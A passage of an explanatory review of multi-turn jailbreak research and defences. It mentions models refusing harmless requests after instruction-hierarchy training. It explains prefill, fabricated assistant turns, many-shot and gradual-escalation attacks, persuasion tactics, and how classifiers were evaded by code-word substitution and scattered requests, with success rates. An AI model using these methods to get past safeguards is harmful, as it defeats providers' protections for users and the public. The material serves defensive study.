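Researchers have since tried to extend safety training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages, instead of all at once, made harmful tokens less likely throughout the reply. The average suppression of these tokens at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models.

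*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a training method designed for ordinary jailbreak prompts also protected against prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. The prefills' average success rate across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but they still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on one of the five, Llama 3 8B. The paper concludes that some models may need training on prefills specifically.

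In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still described the safety training of current models as "known to be shallow". In the same month, *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) used prefill as a harder test because the models it examined already performed almost perfectly on two standard sets of harmful requests.

A model with shallow training can still detect harm after the opening words of its reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens an assistant turn into partly written replies and examined the model's internal activity at that point. This activity separated harmful replies from harmless ones much more clearly than the activity at the last ordinary token did, and the separation became clearer as replies got longer. The information was in the model, but it had little influence on the next word until a new turn appeared to begin.

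### What each method needs from the interface

An attack that uses a single fabricated reply requires the client to write one earlier assistant turn. Many-shot jailbreaking requires hundreds of these turns and a context long enough to hold them. Neither attack works from a chat website in its basic form.

Prefill doesn't require a fabricated history, but the client must be able to write the start of the model's next reply. A provider can therefore block one method without blocking the other. If an API rejects requests that end with an unfinished assistant turn, the client can still fabricate earlier turns. Storing the history on the provider's side prevents that, but the client can still write the start of the next reply if the API accepts prefills. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) examines prefill on open-weight models, which people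 can run without either restriction.

### What the results suggest about the cause

Many-shot jailbreaking looks more like learning from examples than like keeping a commitment. Anil and colleagues found that Claude 2.0's base model followed the same kind of power law on harmless tasks, such as logic puzzles and trivia questions. They regard this as some evidence of a shared mechanism. It isn't proof, because different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape. If the mechanism is shared, a developer who stopped models from learning bad behaviour from the context might also damage their ability to learn useful tasks from it.

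Arora et al. (2024) reach a similar view with a different method in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They model in-context learning as a process that starts with prior odds on each possible task and updates them with every example. They used further training to suppress a behaviour in small models, then tried to bring it back with examples. Their formula accurately predicted when the behaviour would return. This supports the idea that safety training often makes a behaviour less likely at the outset without removing the model's capacity for it.

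Another experiment seems to count against consistency as the explanation. Anil and colleagues swapped the labels in the insult test, so that the fabricated answers appeared under the user's name. This and other changes of format seemed to strengthen the attack, though the swap should have weakened it if the attack relied on the model matching its own earlier conduct. But in a later version of the paper, they report that over many examples, a model's internal representations of unfamiliar labels come to resemble those of the real user and assistant labels. The model may therefore have processed the fabricated answers as the assistant's despite the swap, in which case the swap did not fully remove the assistant's past conduct from the context.

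In the Enron experiment, the fabricated reply agreed to the special mode that the next question relied on, whereas an example in a many-shot prompt answers some other request. A single fabricated acceptance of the request at hand might therefore affect GPT-4 even though a single example did not.

Shallow safety training explains prefill better than it explains fabricated replies in earlier turns. After a fabricated "You're a goofball", the model still has to begin a new reply, where refusal training has the most influence. The fabricated turn can help the attack only by making the model less likely to open with a refusal. In the formula, the fabricated turn is part of x and has to raise P(h₁ | x), whereas a prefill supplies h₁ directly. Training a model to recover in the middle of a reply may therefore do little against a conversation in which the assistant seems to have agreed several turns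 ago.

The two methods also work together. Anil and colleagues added an agreeable opening after every request in a many-shot prompt, including the last. The model then had to continue from that final opening. This made a harmful reply more likely at every prompt length they tested.

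## 2024 to 2026: providers train on and monitor whole conversations

Providers could stop clients from writing assistant turns, but developers use those turns for examples, saved chats and tests. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic mostly kept the conversation format unchanged. They trained models to treat earlier messages differently and set up separate programs to check whole conversations.

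### OpenAI ranks the messages

In April 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed ranking messages by source in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). They argued that jailbreaks and similar attacks work partly because models often give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They compared this to an operating system that lets any program run with full access to the machine. In their ranking, system messages have the highest priority, followed by user messages, then the model's own outputs, then the outputs of tools such as search engines.

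The model should still follow many lower-ranking instructions. If the system message sets up a chatbot that sells cars, the model should comply when a customer asks it to speak Spanish, because the request doesn't conflict with the system message. If the customer tells it to sell him a car for a dollar, which does conflict with the chatbot's job, the model should ignore the instruction if it can continue without following it, and refuse if it can't.

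Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on artificial examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they had a language model write requests with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish. They spread the parts across different levels and trained GPT-3.5 to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For the conflicting ones, they used other models to write attacks, and mostly trained GPT-3.5 to answer as if it had never seen the attacks.

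The trained model resisted attempts to extract its system message 63% better than before. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the researchers had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. It also sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests, a problem the researchers expected to fix with more data.

The gain on jailbreaks is encouraging, but ranking instructions helps most when two of them conflict. Wallace and colleagues point out that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction. In the insult conversation, all the requests come from the same user, so they have the same rank. The attacks in Wallace and colleagues' training data arrived in user messages and search results, and none of the categories they describe involves a forged assistant turn.

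*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this as the first training-based response to the problem. It adds that no published method had yet trained more than three or four levels, or tested every pair of levels against each other.

### Assistant messages carry no authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, sets out a similar ranking. In the version of 27 October, authority runs from root rules through system, developer and user instructions to guidelines. Assistant messages rank below all of these, in a category called "No Authority" that also includes tool outputs and quoted text. No message can override the root rules, which cover the most serious harms. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise two later revisions, from December 2025 and August 2026, and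 mention no change to the status of assistant messages.

This rule applies to fabricated replies. Suppose a developer has told the model not to insult anyone, and the context contains an assistant turn that reads "You're a goofball". The user now asks for the insult "jerk". The earlier insult doesn't weaken the developer's instruction, so the model should refuse. In the Enron experiment, the fabricated reply confirmed that a special mode was on. Under the rule, that confirmation would have had no authority of its own, and the mode would have had only the authority of the user who asked for it.

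The same applies when the model actually wrote the earlier reply. OpenAI tells the model not to let lower-level content, "including its own previous messages", influence how it interprets higher-level principles. A user who gets the model to say "goofball" through gradual escalation should therefore gain no more from that reply than a client who fabricated it.

The rule can't be used to distinguish genuine replies from fabricated ones, because it depends on the role label, which the application sets in either case. The *Model Spec* defines assistant messages as text "sampled from the language model", but it also lets developers send assistant messages that the model never generated. A genuine reply and a fabricated one with the same wording therefore reach the model as the same text.

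A model that followed the rule perfectly wouldn't need to know whether an earlier reply was real or fabricated, since neither could authorise anything. But the rule only covers instructions, and many fabricated replies contain none. The exchanges in a many-shot prompt, for instance, are only examples to imitate. OpenAI can't simply train its models to disregard such examples, because developers rely on them too. The model has to use earlier turns to work out what format and subject the user wants, but not to decide what it's allowed to do.

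Users also often refer back to earlier replies, as in "tell me more about the third one". The *Model Spec* allows for this by letting an instruction delegate authority to text that has none of its own. Users can delegate only their own authority, so referring to an earlier assistant message should never permit something the user could not have requested directly.

All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

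### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation when no one is attacking the model. The company had been reviewing those safeguards after people used ChatGPT during acute mental health crises. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it wrote that the safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many more messages.

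OpenAI's example describes drift rather than gradual escalation, because the person is not working towards a prohibited request and may want the model to keep pointing to the hotline. The statement therefore isn't evidence that deliberate manipulation works, and OpenAI gave no measurements of how quickly the safeguards weakened. Drift and escalation do pose the same technical difficulty, since the model has to respond safely after a long context that may look unlike its training conversations.

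The two also need partly different remedies. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, which might help someone in distress but wouldn't stop an attacker. A filter designed to detect attempts to trick the model might not flag a distressed person's messages.

OpenAI responded in part by switching models during conversations. It said a router sent the parts that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October 2025 the company updated its faster GPT-5 Instant model, reported that it now handled such messages as well as the reasoning models, and began routing them to it instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

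Developers whose safety training consists mostly of single requests can add whole conversations in which earlier messages change the meaning of the last one. OpenAI described work of this kind in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). With help from mental health experts, it had updated its policies and training so that ChatGPT would recognise warning signs that build up over a conversation. The model might then refuse details or calm the situation because of what the user said earlier, even if the latest request looks ordinary by itself.

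OpenAI tested the changes on conversations meant to imitate high-risk situations. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases where the user might harm others. OpenAI did not give the rates before and after. If the 50% is a relative improvement, the rate could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, leaving either 40% or 10% of replies unsafe. A model already 95% reliable could not improve by 50% on the same test, so these cases must have been harder than the ones behind the earlier claim, or different in some other way.

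The May update also addressed users who start a new conversation. When Bing Chat reached its turn limit in 2023, a new session began with an empty context. ChatGPT can now carry over a "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier messages. OpenAI's systems write these notes only in rare, serious cases and keep them for a limited time. In multi-conversation tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI rated the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

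So far this work covers only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI wrote that it might later try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity, where providers worry most about deliberate jailbreaks.

### Microsoft's filter reads the earlier messages

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and use a conversation classifier, a separate model that reads an exchange and flags or blocks disallowed content.

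Microsoft described one such defence on its security blog in April 2024, when its researchers published the Crescendo attack. Microsoft's standard filter read each incoming prompt and rejected those that showed harmful intent, but Crescendo got past it because no single message showed such intent.

Microsoft therefore adapted its input filters, which act before the model replies, to check the earlier conversation along with the newest message. In the insult conversation, the filter could then identify what "it" referred to. Microsoft found that giving its existing detectors this longer text, without improving the detectors themselves, "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo".

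Microsoft also added a separate detection system, which it called AI Watchdog. It is trained on examples of attacks and checks both the user's prompt and the model's output. The main model may come to treat an escalating conversation as normal, but the watchdog has a different job and has not taken part in the conversation. Microsoft argued that a separate system avoids being influenced by malicious instructions. That is probably too strong, since the watchdog is also a model that reads text an attacker has written.

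Microsoft didn't report what share of Crescendo attacks the filter stopped, how often it blocked harmless conversations, or how much it cost to run. In July 2025, Russinovich and Salem still knew of no defence except output filters, which suggests that reading the earlier messages had not solved the problem.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic published much more detail about its own system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) introduced the first version. The "constitution" is a written description of harmful and acceptable kinds of content. Anthropic used it to generate large amounts of artificial training data for the classifiers, and could update them for a new threat by changing the description and generating more data.

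The system had an input classifier that read the prompt and an output classifier that read the reply as the model produced it and could stop the reply partway through. The output classifier did not see the prompt.

The researchers reported that the output classifier defended against many common jailbreaks, including many-shot jailbreaking. This makes sense because the classifier only has to decide whether the new text is harmful and doesn't read the earlier turns, so hundreds of fabricated exchanges can't influence it, though they may influence the model. The same should be true of a single fabricated acceptance.

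However, some replies are harmful only in context. If a user and a model have agreed that "teapot" means "jerk", a classifier that checks only the reply "You're a teapot" cannot detect the insult. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers had beaten the first version this way by having the model replace sensitive terms with harmless ones. Others had beaten the input classifier by scattering pieces of a request through a long, innocent-looking text and having the model put them together.

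These tricks made the model less capable, because it had to decode or encode text while solving a problem. When the researchers tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who got past the classifiers would therefore have received worse answers, but the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a trick that reduces accuracy less.

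### Judging the reply in its context

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It evaluated the prompt first, then checked each new batch of tokens together with the preceding conversation as the model generated its reply. It could therefore connect "teapot" with the earlier agreement.

The exchange classifier was safer in tests but cost about 50% more to run, so the researchers next tried a cascade. A smaller classifier read everything and passed suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decided whether to block them. The small classifier could afford many false alarms, because a false alarm only led to a second check. It cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one, which received about 10% of the traffic. The small classifier's share of the total cost was therefore

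(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/10) = 77%

Most of the remaining cost came from screening harmless conversations, so the final system does this with a linear probe. The probe reuses the numbers that the main model computes internally as it processes each token. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful | text so far) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of internal numbers at the current token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate that such a probe for an open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

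Training a probe to work during a reply is difficult because the training data has only one label for each whole exchange. The same problem applies to gradual escalation. A conversation that opens with the history of playful insults may end in a vocabulary lesson or in abuse, but the opening is harmless either way. A probe trained to predict the final label from the first token onwards would learn to treat that opening as partly suspicious.

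Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight in training to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. They first average its raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't raise an alarm. If z_t is this average at position t, the position's weight is

exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

If the probe scores a conversation's harmless opening at −4 and its harmful ending at 4, the ending counts about 3,000 times as much as the opening. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, and raise its score when the conversation turns harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation also gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages it.

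In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a separate classifier. The system then combines their raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The two make different mistakes, so the combination did better than either alone on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts.

### How well the classifiers worked

Anthropic paid people to attack each system by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five of the eight. An AI judge scored the answers, and an answer had to score at least half as well as one from an unprotected model to count.

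| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries sent by attackers | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

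The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, a little over a quarter of the first system's. But the counts are so small that, if the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the final one would occur about 15% of the time, by a rough calculation that treats queries as independent. The evidence that reading the whole exchange helps is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce so large an improvement over the first system less than 5% of the time. This comparison is still imperfect, because the systems protected different Claude models and the researchers changed the questions and payments between rounds.

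The attackers found four strategies that worked on all eight questions against the first system, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one against the exchange classifier after 100 hours. They found none against the cascade, but experts outside the paid programme found at least one, with considerable effort and automated tools. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding any.

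The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported for the original classifiers, which also increased computation by 23%. Most of that improvement can't be due to the new design, because the older two-classifier design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. The refusal rate also depends on the developers' blocking threshold. The new design's clearest benefit is that it uses over 95% less computation than the rebuilt version.

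The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long trial that ended on 1 January 2026, in which the system judged real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. It includes all flagged messages, some of which may have been genuine attempts to get dangerous information, so it is not a rate of false refusals. If one message in 2,000 is flagged, most users would never encounter a refusal. When tested by itself, though, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did.

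These results don't separate gradual escalation or fabricated replies from other attacks, so they can't show how well the classifiers protect against either. They also cover only weapons. Many of the original Crescendo tests involved misinformation or insults, which this constitution doesn't cover. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a similar two-stage system for biology, in which a fast classifier identifies the topic and a second one that uses more compute then examines the content.

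### Tests with a simulated user

Providers also test how the model itself behaves over several messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, has a section on multi-turn testing, separate from its tests of single requests.

Anthropic reported more recent results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, in October 2026. The *Transparency Hub* (2026), which summarises the company's system cards, describes two tests of whether Claude follows rules about elections. One used 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, each in a single message. In the other, a second AI model followed instructions from Anthropic's policy experts to play a user who tried over several messages to get Claude to break the rules. A conversation counted as a success only if Claude responded appropriately throughout.

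| Appropriate throughout the conversation | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the API, without added instructions | 93% | 99% |
| On the claude.ai website, with Anthropic's standing instructions | 87% | 98% |

Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful single requests and refused one legitimate one. The single-message test would not have revealed the model's few failures in conversation, which is a good reason to run both tests. Haiku 5.5 did much better than Haiku 4.5, especially on the website, where the failure rate fell from 13% to 2%.

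The result covers one policy area and depends on the simulated user's skill. Human testers in 2024 had broken defences that stopped automated attacks, so an experienced person might do better than the simulation. An attacker can also try again in a new conversation. Over 20 independent conversations on the website, someone as skilled as the simulated user would have a 33% chance of making Haiku 5.5 fail at least once, compared with 94% for Haiku 4.5.

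OpenAI's figures from May 2026 aren't comparable with Anthropic's. They measure improvement instead of the share of safe conversations. They also concern users whose risk becomes clear gradually, while Anthropic's simulated user was trying to break the rules.

### Ending conversations and suspending accounts

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation. It developed this mainly as a precaution in case AI models have welfare that matters morally (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). The model may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It should not do so if the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

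This feature is a weak defence against gradual escalation. A user who escalates successfully gets few refusals, so the model may never end the conversation. If the model does end it, the user can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The feature also exists only in Anthropic's consumer chat products, so it doesn't stop clients from fabricating replies through the API.

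Suspending an account is harder to get around, because it affects every later conversation. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said that when users appear to be planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of human reviewers. The reviewers can ban the account, and OpenAI may contact the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had banned or how often reviewers found that its systems had flagged someone wrongly.

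OpenAI added warnings and temporary pauses in access to ChatGPT as part of its work against child sexual exploitation, according to an entry for 16 November 2026 in *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, which collects companies' announcements. Like Bing's daily cap in 2023, a pause limits how quickly someone can retry, but it applies only to users whose behaviour OpenAI has flagged.

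## 2025 and 2026: does consistency explain why escalation works?

Gradual escalation often works, but researchers disagree about why, and the reason affects which defences are worth building. If models tend to stay consistent with what they have already granted, training them not to defer to earlier replies should help. If escalation works by making a harmful topic look harmless, a classifier that reads the whole conversation is a better defence. If it works mainly by giving the attacker more tries, limiting retries could help a lot.

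### Four explanations

Suppose a user gets a model to say "goofball" and then "jerk", which it would have refused to say at the start. One explanation is that models have learned a human-like tendency to be consistent, because they learn from text written by people, who usually follow through on what they have agreed to. Of the possible explanations, this is the closest to the foot-in-the-door effect that Freedman and Fraser reported in 1966.

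The model may also simply be continuing a pattern. When the context contains a request for an insult, an insult, and then another request, the most likely next text is another insult. Many-shot jailbreaking seems to work this way, and its effect grows as a power law in the number of examples.

Or the earlier exchange may have made the request look like harmless banter. Finally, the user may have succeeded only because a longer conversation offers more chances.

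Each explanation suggests a different test:

| Explanation | A change that should weaken the effect |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Have someone other than the assistant say "goofball" |
| Continuing a pattern | Have the assistant agree to tease the user, without giving an example |
| Harmless appearance | Have the user state that the insult is meant to hurt |
| More attempts | Give the plain request for "jerk" the same number of tries |

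The first two explanations, consistency and pattern continuation, are hard to tell apart because a language model can only be consistent by continuing a text. Having someone else say "goofball" would also disrupt a pattern in which the assistant gives the insults. The clearest difference is that a promise alone should make escalation more effective if consistency matters, while a pattern needs examples. Several explanations could be true at once.

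### A smaller request first

The request for "jerk" comes from *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether seven classic principles of persuasion work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One of the researchers was Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose book *Influence* sets out the principles.

To test the principle of commitment, the user first asked for a milder insult and then for "jerk". In a second version, the user asked how to make a harmless compound and then a regulated drug. Meincke and colleagues ran 1,000 conversations in each condition and had a language model judge the final replies. Making the smaller request first raised compliance from 18.8% to 100% for the insult and from 0.7% to 100% for the drug. None of the other six principles produced 100% compliance with either request.

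More attempts can't explain this, because each conversation contained the target request only once. But the control was the target request alone, while the other condition added an earlier message, a reply in which the assistant complied, an example of the kind of answer the user wanted, and a setting in which such questions seemed normal. So the experiment shows that an earlier related exchange can have a huge effect, but not which part of it matters.

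The controls for the other principles offer some clues. They used no persuasion, but they surrounded the same two requests with different words.

| What came with the request | Insult | Regulated drug |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.8% | 0.7% |
| A smaller request that the model had granted | 100% | 100% |
| An earlier exchange in which the assistant offered to help with a task | 13.2% | 47.9% |
| Small talk and a polite request for a favour | 28.3% | 99.9% |

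With the drug, small talk worked about as well (99.9%) as a smaller request (100%). The model had not granted any request during the small talk, so neither consistency nor a pattern of earlier answers can explain the 99.9%. The most likely reason is that the wording made the question look like ordinary chemistry, which might also explain the 100%.

For the insult, by contrast, neither the small talk nor the general offer of help brought compliance close to 100%, so the earlier insult itself seems to have mattered. The offer of help is also the closest thing in the study to a bare promise. With that offer, compliance was slightly lower than for the plain request in the case of the insult, but much higher in the case of the drug. This isn't a clean test, because the user in that condition also mentioned having unlimited time.

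It is also unclear whether the commitment conversations all began with the same model reply. For two other principles, reciprocity and scarcity, Meincke and colleagues sampled the model's first reply once and reused it in all the later conversations, but they don't state whether they did this for commitment. If they did, the 100% success rate across 1,000 conversations applies to one particular reply. A rate covering many slightly different replies would be better evidence of a general effect. Either way, the experiment couldn't show that the model must have written the first reply itself, since the same words would have the same effect if a client had fabricated them.

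Meincke and colleagues also tested three more insults and two more drugs. Across this larger set, the average effect of all seven principles fell from 39 percentage points to 28, but commitment remained the most reliable. The principles together had much less effect on GPT-4o, a larger model. In 22 of 49 combinations of request and principle, there was no measurable effect because the model always complied with the control or never complied at all. In the other 27, compliance rose from 23% to 33%.

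They note that the effects on GPT-4o mini were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments. The foot-in-the-door effect in people is usually small, and researchers who try to replicate it sometimes find no effect. A rise from 0.7% to 100% is far larger, so a tendency learned from people is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### The 2026 study of reasoning models

In May 2026 the team published a larger study in *PNAS*. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that reason before answering would resist the same tactics. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and condition, or 126,000 in all.

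Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Each principle raised compliance on every model, and the increase was statistically significant in 19 of the 21 cases. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results, because the results depend heavily on how they worded each one.

*Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the overall rates count compliance "in some capacity", including answers that left out quantities or temperatures. The 83% is therefore not the share of conversations that produced usable instructions. The researchers also chose substances that the models sometimes refused to explain and sometimes explained in a pilot test. This left room for an effect in either direction, but it makes the rates a poor guide to how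 often these models comply with dangerous requests in general.

The control for commitment was again the plain request, so it had the same weakness as in 2025. But the reciprocity test provides a useful comparison, apparently by accident. In its published example, the user supplied instructions for an easier, related substance before making the main request, whereas in the commitment example the model itself gave instructions for the same substance.

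| What came before the main request | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| Instructions from the user, as a photograph | 24% |
| Instructions from the user, written out by hand | 31% |
| Instructions from the model, in answer to a smaller request | 83% |

Compliance was lower with the user's instructions than for the plain request, which suggests that related material in the context is not enough to make the request look harmless. It seems to matter that the material appears as the assistant's own answer, as both the consistency and the pattern explanations would predict. In another control, the user merely claimed that the model had discussed such procedures before, and compliance was only 19%.

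These comparisons are between conditions that the researchers did not intend to compare, and the wording differs in other ways. A user who offers an unrequested favour may look manipulative. Meincke and colleagues found that the models sometimes noted in their written reasoning that the user was trying to persuade them. The researchers told Dolan that compliance "plummets" when this happens.

Meincke and colleagues think the most plausible cause is training. Human text contains many examples of people keeping their commitments, and developers then reward models for seeming cooperative. That would explain the results, but so would models simply continuing a pattern, and the experiments measured only what the models did. Two of the researchers also told Dolan that a model is more likely to comply if it is told that most people in a survey favoured complying, but not if the survey was of AIs.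 This fits a tendency learned from human behaviour, though it concerns social proof rather than commitment. A similar test for commitment could attribute the earlier "goofball" to another AI.

### The resampling objection

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks over several messages with repeated attempts at a single message, because an attack that sends ten messages and counts as a success if any reply complies has ten chances. If a plain request succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent tries in new conversations will succeed at least once 65% of the time. So an escalating attack with ten chances has to succeed more than 65% of the time, not just more than 10%, before escalation can be credited.

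In *SoK*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 methods of multi-message jailbreaking and ran an experiment comparing a direct request with two longer conversations of comparable length. In one, which they call persistence, the attacker reworded the same request after each refusal. In the other, the attacker escalated gradually, using the Foot-In-The-Door method.

| Approach | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
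|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Persistence | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Gradual escalation | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Asking persistently worked barely better than asking once, so a long conversation isn't enough to weaken a model's refusals. The content of the earlier messages made a difference. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues conclude that success depends more on how the attacker organises the conversation than on its length or the number of requests.

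But persistence is an unfair test of repeated attempts, because each refusal stays in the context and makes another one more likely. An attacker who wanted more chances would start a new conversation each time. If every direct request to GPT-4o had an independent 12% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in ten new conversations would be 72%, almost exactly the rate for escalation. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same calculation gives 40%, against 44% for escalation.

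That calculation overstates how well resampling would work, because some requests are harder than others. At the other extreme, if GPT-4o always granted the same 12% of requests and never granted the rest, ten tries would still succeed on only 12% of them. The true figure lies somewhere between 12% and 72%. The experiment had no condition with fresh tries, so its results can't be used to narrow that range.

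### Budgets and judges in a modular benchmark

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined how much these attacks depend on extra tries. They rebuilt five automated attacks from interchangeable parts, such as the program that writes the messages and the rule for when to retry. They ran each attack on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench under two budgets. The larger budget followed the attack's original design, with up to 50 messages. The smaller budget allowed ten messages, up to three retries per step and no fresh starts.

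They also varied the judge. Each attack had come with its own definition of success, so the researchers checked how often three different judges all agreed that an attack had worked. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Attack | Larger budget, own judge | Smaller budget, own judge | Smaller budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
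| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |

Extra tries explain much of the success of some attacks. The success rate of ActorBreaker, which can start again from a different angle, fell by more than half with the smaller budget. Crescendo's rate didn't fall on GPT-4o and changed by about three points or less on the other three models, which suggests that Crescendo doesn't rely on dozens of retries. This result doesn't fully answer the resampling objection, because even the smaller budget allowed ten messages and the benchmark didn't test a plain request repeated ten times.

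The choice of judge made an even bigger difference to Foot-In-The-Door. With the larger budget, its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree, while Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%. Requiring agreement may miss some real successes, but this would affect Crescendo too. Zhang and colleagues attribute the largest drops to permissive judges. The high success rates for escalation in Li, Wulianghai and colleagues' experiment are therefore less certain, because it used the same kind of attack.

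Foot-In-The-Door relies most openly on consistency, since its program sometimes prompts the model to revise an answer for the sake of consistency. In the strictest comparison, it came last or second to last on all four models. That is mild evidence against consistency as the main cause, but the attack is also handicapped by planning its messages in advance, while Crescendo and X-Teaming write each one in response to the target's latest reply.

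Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts between the attacks. Crescendo's success fell substantially when they replaced its way of writing messages with another attack's, and changing how it reworded or retried messages had a more moderate effect. The best results came from combining Crescendo's messages with X-Teaming's rules for rewording and retrying, which beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models.

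Li, Wulianghai and colleagues found something similar when they tested the components of ActorAttack, an automated method that approaches its goal through several related subjects. Giving it more subjects raised its success, but the gains levelled off. Removing the step-by-step reasoning that led up to the final request reduced its success much more than limiting the number of subjects did.

### Are small steps necessary?

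A second experiment by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues varied the questions that came before a harmful request from AdvBench. The questions came from an existing collection that rated them by harmfulness. They became steadily more harmful in one condition, stayed mild throughout in another, and came in random order in a third. Each condition used the same number of messages.

| Model | Steadily more harmful | Mild throughout | Random order |
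|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Steady escalation clearly beat a series of mild questions only on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, although the paper presents it as the strongest approach on every model. It was never worse than the other approaches, but it tied with mild questions on both Vicuna models, and its lead over them was 10 points or less on three other models. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 requests per model, so the 8-point lead on ChatGLM would be four requests.

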